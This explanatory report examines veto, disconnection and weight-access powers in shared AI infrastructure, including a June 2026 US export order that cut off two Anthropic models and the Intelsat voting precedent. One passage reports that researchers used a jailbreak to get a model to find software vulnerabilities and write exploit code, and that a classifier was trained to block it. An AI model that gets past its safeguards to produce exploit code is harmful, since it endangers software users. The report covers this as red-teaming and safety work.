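# Veto, disconnection and access rights in shared AI infrastructure

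## What is shared, and three powers that members fear

Shared AI infrastructure is the compute, models or services that several states or firms depend on, and over which each has or seeks some control. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who can read the weights can copy the model and run it. Sharing infrastructure spreads a cost that few parties can afford alone, but it also makes each party vulnerable to its partners and to the host state. The host state is the one where the machines are located, and its courts and police can reach them.

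### What the parties pool

In the simplest arrangement, members share chips and buildings. They pay for a data centre together, divide up the machine time, and each run their own work. They can also share a training run, pooling money, chips and staff to make a single model. Once the model exists, they have to settle who holds its weights. Every member might get a copy, or one operator might keep the only copy and let members send requests to the model over a network. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized states build advanced AI jointly and leaves this choice to the founders, who could license the model, run it centrally, release it openly or combine these approaches.

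A member with its own copy of the weights, and chips to run them on, can keep using the model after a quarrel. So can a member that joined in bad faith, or a thief who steals the weights from the most careless member. A member that has only the service loses the model when it is disconnected. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace this to a physical difference: an owner can keep people away from hardware, but data, algorithms and trained models are so easy to copy that restricting them is much harder.

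The economic case for sharing the training run is that its cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. Training requires a large payment before anyone can use the model, while the cost of running it grows with each user, and each country can bear that expense for its own population. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run, at about $0.5 billion in 2025, will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They multiply a 2025 estimate, which excludes salaries, by 2.4 each year. They project that the cost of the leading chip cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These extrapolations are probably low. They note that the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected training runs to cost $5 to $10 billion by 2026.

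### Who has the compute

*Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI, draws on customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have received roughly 18%. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so chips delivered in those years must make up nearly all of the capacity now running.

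The American share is still rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78% of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average. Epoch AI's older, much-quoted figures for May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. Those figures counted the performance of known clusters instead of shipments, so the gap between 15% and 10% doesn't prove that China's share fell. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

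The states most likely to pool compute are in a worse position than China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. The biggest American technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. Money alone does not close the gap quickly, because demand for the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, still exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026).

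The leader is not self-sufficient either. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the layers AI depends on, from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and skilled people, and concludes that almost no country could control all of them.

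A cheaper option is to skip joint training and use models whose weights a developer has published. No one can easily take back a file that a state has already downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can forbid military or commercial uses, and that governments will press developers to stop publishing once models become dangerous enough to matter for national security. They are arguing for a partnership, so they have reason to rate the alternatives poorly, but their objection holds for future models, even if it doesn't hold for those a state already has.

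A machine can stand in one country and belong to a company from another. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also notes that companies seem to own most of what the chip designer Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support for national ends. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows the same split between location and ownership along the whole supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions it records, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. The report adds that having a headquarters or a factory in a country is not enough to establish that its government has control.

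### Blocking, disconnecting, reading

A party *blocks* when it stops a decision that the others want, such as starting a training run, or keeps a would-be participant out. If it can do so alone, it has a veto. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal is enough to block under a given voting rule.

*Forced disconnection* ends a party's use of the infrastructure against the party's will, by law, contract or technical means. It can also be partial. Abecassis and colleagues list slower or poorer service as a threat alongside a full cut-off.

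*Reading another party's weights* means obtaining them in a form that one can copy and run. The weights may belong to the whole group or to a single member that trained its own model on the shared machines.

These powers do different kinds of damage. A member that loses a vote on a new training run keeps what it already had, while a disconnected member loses something it was using, perhaps something its hospitals or tax office relied on. Reading the model's weights takes away nothing the victim would notice, because the model keeps working as before. Partners can reverse a block at the next meeting and restore a connection in an afternoon, but they cannot take back a copy of the weights. A vote helps protect a member from being overruled. To guard against disconnection, a member needs either an enforceable right to use the infrastructure (an access right) or spare capacity at home. The only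 protection against copying is to keep the weights unreadable from the start.

Governments' stated worries are mostly about being disconnected and having their data read. Tanner and colleagues report that export controls, laws that ban or license transfers of goods, technology or services to foreigners, have made other countries aware of the danger of being cut off. Some also fear that a foreign government will claim legal access to their data or force a foreign provider to cooperate.

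### Four places where a power can sit

Suppose five states, A to E, build a data centre together on A's territory. Each of the three powers can come from votes in the consortium, A's law, physical possession of the machine, or possession of a cryptographic key, a secret number needed to start the chips or read the files.

| Where the power sits | Blocking | Forced disconnection | Reading weights |
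|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | Refusing consent to a training run or a new member | Voting to suspend a member | Voting to show the weights to an outsider |
| The host state's law | Denying a permit or an export licence | Ordering the operator to stop serving a member | Ordering the operator to hand over files |
| Possession of the machine | Declining to start the job | Pulling out the network cable | Copying the weights from disk or memory |
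| Possession of a key | Withholding a signature that the chips require | Letting a member's licence to run expire | Decrypting the stored file |

A safeguard in one row does little for the others. If the founding treaty requires all five members to agree before any member loses access, State E can veto its own suspension, but a court in A can still order the operator to stop serving E. A legal order also cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models, in June 2026. If the treaty shields the site from A's courts, A's technicians still have physical access to the machines. Encrypting the weights protects them from technicians who copy disks, but it doesn't stop technicians from switching off the power, and it transfers the power to read the weights to whoever keeps the key.

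The operator's home state also has legal reach over the centre, wherever it is built. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, sets out two principles. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory. Several states, including the United States and China, also require their own companies to comply with government demands for data stored anywhere in the world. If the five states hire an American cloud company to run the centre in A, the operator would be subject to the laws of both A and the United States, which may not be a member.

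### The arithmetic of k of n

When a power is exercised by a vote or with a key, the members can decide how many of them are needed to use it. A threshold rule, written *k* of *n*, lets any *k* of the *n* parties act together, but no fewer. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, such as two thirds.

The number that can block follows directly. A proposal fails when fewer than *k* members agree, which happens as soon as *n* − *k* + 1 refuse. The number that can collude is *k* itself, since any *k* members can do whatever the rule covers without asking the others. For the five states this gives:

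| Rule | Enough to act, or to collude | Enough to block | Members the rest can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Under 3 of 5, states A, B and C can run the project as they like, and D and E together cannot stop them. Under 4 of 5, D and E together can stop them. Under 5 of 5, any member can stop the others alone. The last column matters for keys as well as votes, since a member may be missing because of a fire or a coup rather than an objection. If opening the weights takes all five parts of a key and one part is lost, nobody can open them again.

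How the parties word the question matters as much as the threshold. When four of five members must agree, any two can block a decision. If the vote is *to disconnect* a member, E is safe while one other state supports it. If the machines serve E only *as long as* four of five keep signing a renewal, two hostile states can cut E off by not signing.

Members can also have unequal numbers of votes. If A has two votes, the other four members have one each, and a decision needs four of the six votes, then A can pass a decision with any two other members and block one with any one of them. The other four can act without A only if they all agree.

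A threshold rule can be enforced without anyone counting votes. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys each, because every group of five must face at least one lock that they cannot open but any sixth scientist can. Five states using padlocks for a 3 of 5 rule would need ten locks and six keys each. Shamir's method instead uses arithmetic to divide a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them restore it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Under a 3 of 5 rule, the owners can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, and a spy who steals two pieces learns nothing about it.

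He also wrote that mutual consent would be ideal in a group whose members distrust each other, but that the veto such a rule gives each member "can paralyze the activities of the group". The central difficulty of shared AI infrastructure is that a rule that protects a member from the others also lets that member hold them up. Lowering *k* frees the group to act but removes that protection.

Sastry and colleagues encounter this difficulty in a proposal they call speculative and would reserve for extreme cases. Chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed to approve it. The scheme spreads power, because nobody can start a dangerous run alone, but it also gives enormous power to every party able to refuse. The signatories would need to know enough about the run to judge it, which means showing them details that its owner may want to keep secret.

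Refusal costs money even when the holdout eventually agrees, because it causes delay. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Their model describes a commercial site with a single owner. In a consortium, the members would share that loss, and a member that minded the delay less than its partners did could bargain by threatening to cause it.

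## The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world. Foreign users had no copy of the weights and relied on a service run by an American company, which American law could reach within an afternoon.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Several allied institutions had only just gained access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line of models. In April the company had started Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in critical software. On 2 June it admitted around 150 more organisations in 15 countries, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). One of them was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It was the first EU agency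 to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Uppsala University (2026) also names NATO.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

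At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

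Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to serve Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The public had used the model for three days before losing it for more than two weeks. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its international partners, although the law no longer required a licence.

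It is unclear what ENISA and NATO lost. Uppsala University reports that they received Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later, but Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, and Capacity identifies the earlier model as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order did not affect the company's other models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did lose access to systems it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

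### Why Americans lost the models too

Lutnick's order covered exports to any other country and access by "foreign persons", a legal category that includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. As worded, it applied to a French student in Boston because of her nationality, an American in Paris because of his location, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans in the United States.

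Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address may show where a customer lives, but not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, so the company could not keep serving people while it built a checking system.

Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough anyway, because many businesses build AI models into their own software, where a sales tool or a coding agent sends requests in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that an American company could breach the controls if its systems passed on requests from a foreign employee or contractor. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was in this position because some of its developers are Canadians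 working from Canada.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. It has often used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

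Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used that power before. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation matches Lutnick's stated reason, the risk that such services would get hold of the models, but it is a much weaker basis for cutting off, for example, a hospital in Canada.

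It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends text to Fable 5 and gets text back, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have that power.

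Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's order named the models, not their answers. Commerce could also argue that access is an export because it allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay compares this to working backwards from a finished program towards its source code. A skilled engineer can do that with ordinary software, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

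Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls that basis "novel and uncertain". Legion sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has decided the matter, so the government could send a similar letter without contradicting any ruling.

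### The jailbreak and the settlement

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

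The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. It argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying that standard generally would halt new releases across the industry.

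Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models whose weights anyone can download. If that is right, the order kept little from Chinese military intelligence that it didn't already have, at least for this jailbreak. These are the company's own tests, though, and the government has not published its assessment.

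Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

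Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Four days later the company specified that it would let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and compute for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

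Some of this continued work already under way, and nobody outside the talks knows which promises the government required. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that private letters settled the dispute and left no published standard for imposing or lifting such an order. The think tank worries that companies will become less open about weaknesses in their models if openness can lead to a recall.

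### One signature

In the terms of the threshold rule, Lutnick could act alone and no one could block him. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and that there was no interagency review in this case. The order could therefore take effect the day it was signed, while loosening it took two weeks of almost daily meetings.

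Anthropic had no formal notice period. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They could not suspend the order themselves. The only court challenge came from Legion, a customer.

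Allied governments had no part in the procedure, even though their agencies were among the users. The partial return on 26 June gave nobody a lasting right, because Lutnick reserved the power to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress replace such letters with a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits and court review.

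### The limits on GPT-5.6

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers, each of whom the government had approved by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI would propose names and officials would respond. They also report the objection that the government had published no criteria and offered no appeal to those it left out.

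OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to design a voluntary system through which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but that system did not exist yet.

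The arrangement may not have been entirely voluntary. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that the government "barred" the public release and later removed the restriction. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and Kessler was fairly open about the connection. When a congressman asked him in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

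### What allies asked for, and what they got

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. They discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the partners might be countries or companies. French President Macron said he had made a forceful plea for access, and warned that American AI firms could lose value if they turned access on and off like a light (Newsday, 2026).

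The leaders left without a scheme, but their joint statement of 17 June promised closer coordination and assigned officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Lutnick's second letter, nine days later, used the phrase "trusted partners", but Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) noted that the beneficiaries were large American firms and government agencies. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the rule-making process, so that they would apply similar standards rather than have them "imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

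The EU had a second chance to bargain on 23 June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI, while both models were still offline. France had at first opposed joining. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France gave way after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU official who signed in Washington, mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal one.

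Europe therefore gained no freedom over what it buys, only some over what it sells. Pax Silica may also come with obligations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter to allied governments, which Reuters reported on in August. The draft says that signing the declaration is a commitment, and that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The obvious target is an AI organisation that China launched in July, but the wording could also cover allies' attempts to build their own capacity. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

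The American AI Exports Program may be another route to access. It offers approved groups of US companies financing help and easier export licences for selling AI abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) cautioned in August that the program's exact form was still unknown. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the European Commission published an action plan in July that aims to create formal channels for secure access to advanced AI.

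By mid-October, Reiners still reported no guarantee. He also writes that US controls on frontier models "have only tightened" since the G7 talks. That is hard to reconcile with the order's withdrawal on 30 June, after which allies had service again on the same terms as before.

### A kill switch or a clumsy safety measure

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, treat the June order as evidence that Washington has a kill switch, a technical or legal means of stopping a system quickly from outside. They conclude that much of the world depends on the "whims" of the US government for advanced AI, and see the two episodes as the beginnings of a system of restricted access. They expect the restrictions to become more aggressive if American models pull further ahead. Brookings similarly concludes that a country can keep its formal sovereignty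 and still lose practical control of systems that its health service or army relies on.

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the fear is overblown. He thinks officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop selling. He notes that in 2025 the same administration relaxed controls on chip sales to China because it feared handing the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

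The evidence on motive favours Reiners. The order affected American customers and Anthropic's own researchers, it came with no known demand on any ally, and the government spent the next two weeks negotiating a way out. But motive gives little protection to those who depend on the service. A single official showed that he could end foreign access in an afternoon, and neither Congress nor a court has since limited that power. Reiners himself thinks Washington wants to keep the option of using its dominance when convenient, and he urges it to guarantee access.

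His argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because much of the cost came from Anthropic's inability to tell foreigners from Americans. Two weeks later that problem was largely solved. Under the second letter, approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign ones were still waiting, and the list for GPT-5.6 also let officials choose users one by one. Law firms were meanwhile advising companies to record which of their staff were foreign nationals. The better companies can sort their users, the less an order against foreigners will cost at home. The loss of foreign sales and trust, which Macron warned about, would remain.

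The episode is also weak evidence of how much damage a longer cut-off would do. Fable 5 was three days old, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Legion still told the court that the harm was "existential". A government that had run its tax office on one model for two years would presumably find switching harder.

### Two narrower cut-offs

A 2025 dispute shows how easily a single person can be disconnected. In February, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as an institution, but acknowledged a process that ended with the sanctioned official being disconnected.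 It remains unclear who made the decision.

The sanctions made Microsoft liable without anyone having to send it a letter about a particular mailbox, so someone inside the company had to decide what the law required. Losing one user cost Microsoft almost nothing at first, but it may have lost more business later. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from Germany.

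The United States also has a narrower rule for compute, which since 19 November 2026 has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The rule is published and targets a rival, not allies. Because the licence applies to the chips, BIS also seems to avoid the argument over whether remote use is itself an export.

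The chip rule hinders making new models more than using existing ones. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 Business Times report. Kimi weights already downloaded will keep working.

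## Intelsat: a dominant member that needed some allied votes

When the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its allies had no vote. But in 1964, when it was the only country that had launched communications satellites, it gave its allies votes over a shared satellite system. The system belonged to Intelsat, an international organisation, and carried telephone calls and television between continents. Governments joined by treaty, and each either invested directly or named a telephone company or post office to invest. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the satellites for the first fifteen years.

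*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, presents Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. It argues that Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and that both the United States and its allies did better than if the Americans had acted alone.

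### Why the United States shared the system

The United States had the means to go ahead by itself. The State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* includes a position paper that American officials wrote for talks with European governments in Rome in February 1964. The officials wrote that Europe would need at least several years to launch a communications satellite on its own rockets, and many years to launch a competing system. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares that June, and it had ordered its first satellite before any other country signed up.

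The reasons for sharing were mostly political. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The reply recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. Officials wanted the system to reach developing countries and spread American influence there. Grosselin describes this as putting collaboration, especially with newly independent states, above short-term economic gain. The likely alternative was a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T was planning satellites in medium orbits, which needed more expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries.

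The United States needed some foreign consent in any case, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end and the international body that assigned radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

Forethought stresses that the United States chose a joint system before any ally had pressed for one. By 1964, though, the allies were bargaining hard over its terms. COMSAT wanted to deal with them one at a time, but 22 European governments had formed a conference and replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. The Rome paper noted that the United States' bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, while it had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It also predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation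 in return for letting COMSAT run the interim one. The two sides struck roughly that bargain, with American control at first and a duty to renegotiate later.

### What members received

Members paid a charge for each unit of satellite capacity they used. The charge included a return on the capital invested, which went back to members in proportion to their investment. Their companies could compete for contracts, but had to match the best bids on quality, price and delivery. The managers had to spread the work among countries in line with what each had paid in only when bids were comparable.

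They also received the technology, with limits. Contractors had to disclose the inventions and technical data from Intelsat's work, and any member could use these royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own equipment. Information about rockets and launches was excluded.

Each country could own and run the ground station through which it connected. Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them.

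### The voting rule of 1964

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the treaty and its annex, which lists a quota for each founder. A member's quota was its percentage of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The Americans briefed Soviet diplomats in Geneva in June 1964. The diplomats objected to a majority that rested on telephone calls and took little account of television.

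| Founding members | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve smaller European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip for the annex's figure of 61.0%, because the founders' quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. The difference matters because the treaty let new members take up to 17% of the votes between them, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion. Each founder therefore kept at least 83% of its original quota. For the United States, that meant at least 50.63 votes, a majority however many members joined. Starting from 60.1, the same calculation gives 49.9, which is below the 50.5% floor that Forethought reports.

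The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters, and the United States had that alone. It could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes in total to attend, but they did not have to agree with it.

The treaty required more votes for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and the terms for new members. These decisions needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which under the founders' quotas meant 73.5 votes out of 100. All the other founders together had only 39 votes, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States, although the treaty never mentions an American veto.

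The United States needed 12.5 votes from its allies. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so even with all three it was 4.0 short. It needed at least one European government, and any one of Britain, France or West Germany would have closed the gap. The Europeans' 30.5 votes could stop any of the fourteen kinds of decision if they all held together, but not if one of those three defected.

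### What changed after 60 days

The Europeans could block some of these decisions for only 60 days. If the committee had not agreed within that time of a proposal, the extra votes the United States needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could then go ahead even if all of Europe opposed it. Britain had 8.4, so its support alone was not quite enough.

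The fit is so exact that it was almost certainly deliberate. American negotiators had insisted on bringing in Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the European bloc. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, reports that the 60-day rule was meant to stop the Europeans from blocking decisions indefinitely.

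The fallback applied only to the choice of satellite for basic global coverage, and to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and the experimental one before it. For later generations of satellites, and for the other matters on the list, the requirement stayed at 12.5 however long the committee argued. The negotiators had limited how long a deadlock could last where the United States was in the greatest hurry. A united Europe could delay the first global system by 60 days at each disputed step, but could not stop it.

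Newcomers weakened Europe's position further, because the 12.5 threshold stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle reach 12.5 with their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support. Forethought's statement that reaching the threshold required some European votes is therefore true of the founding members, but not necessarily of the roughly 69 members Intelsat had by 1969.

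### Control that did not depend on the special majorities

The list of fourteen decisions covered the general standards for ground stations, but not the approval of a particular station or the allotment of satellite capacity to each member. Under the text of the treaty, the American majority could settle these last two matters alone. However, the committee had to meet members' requests for capacity as far as feasible, and the treaty called for a tribunal to hear legal disputes. A supplementary agreement on arbitration opened for signature in June 1965 but was still not in force when Britain printed the treaty the following April.

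Expulsion was harder. The committee could expel only a member that had failed to pay, after its rights had been suspended for three months, and the decision needed the additional 12.5 votes.

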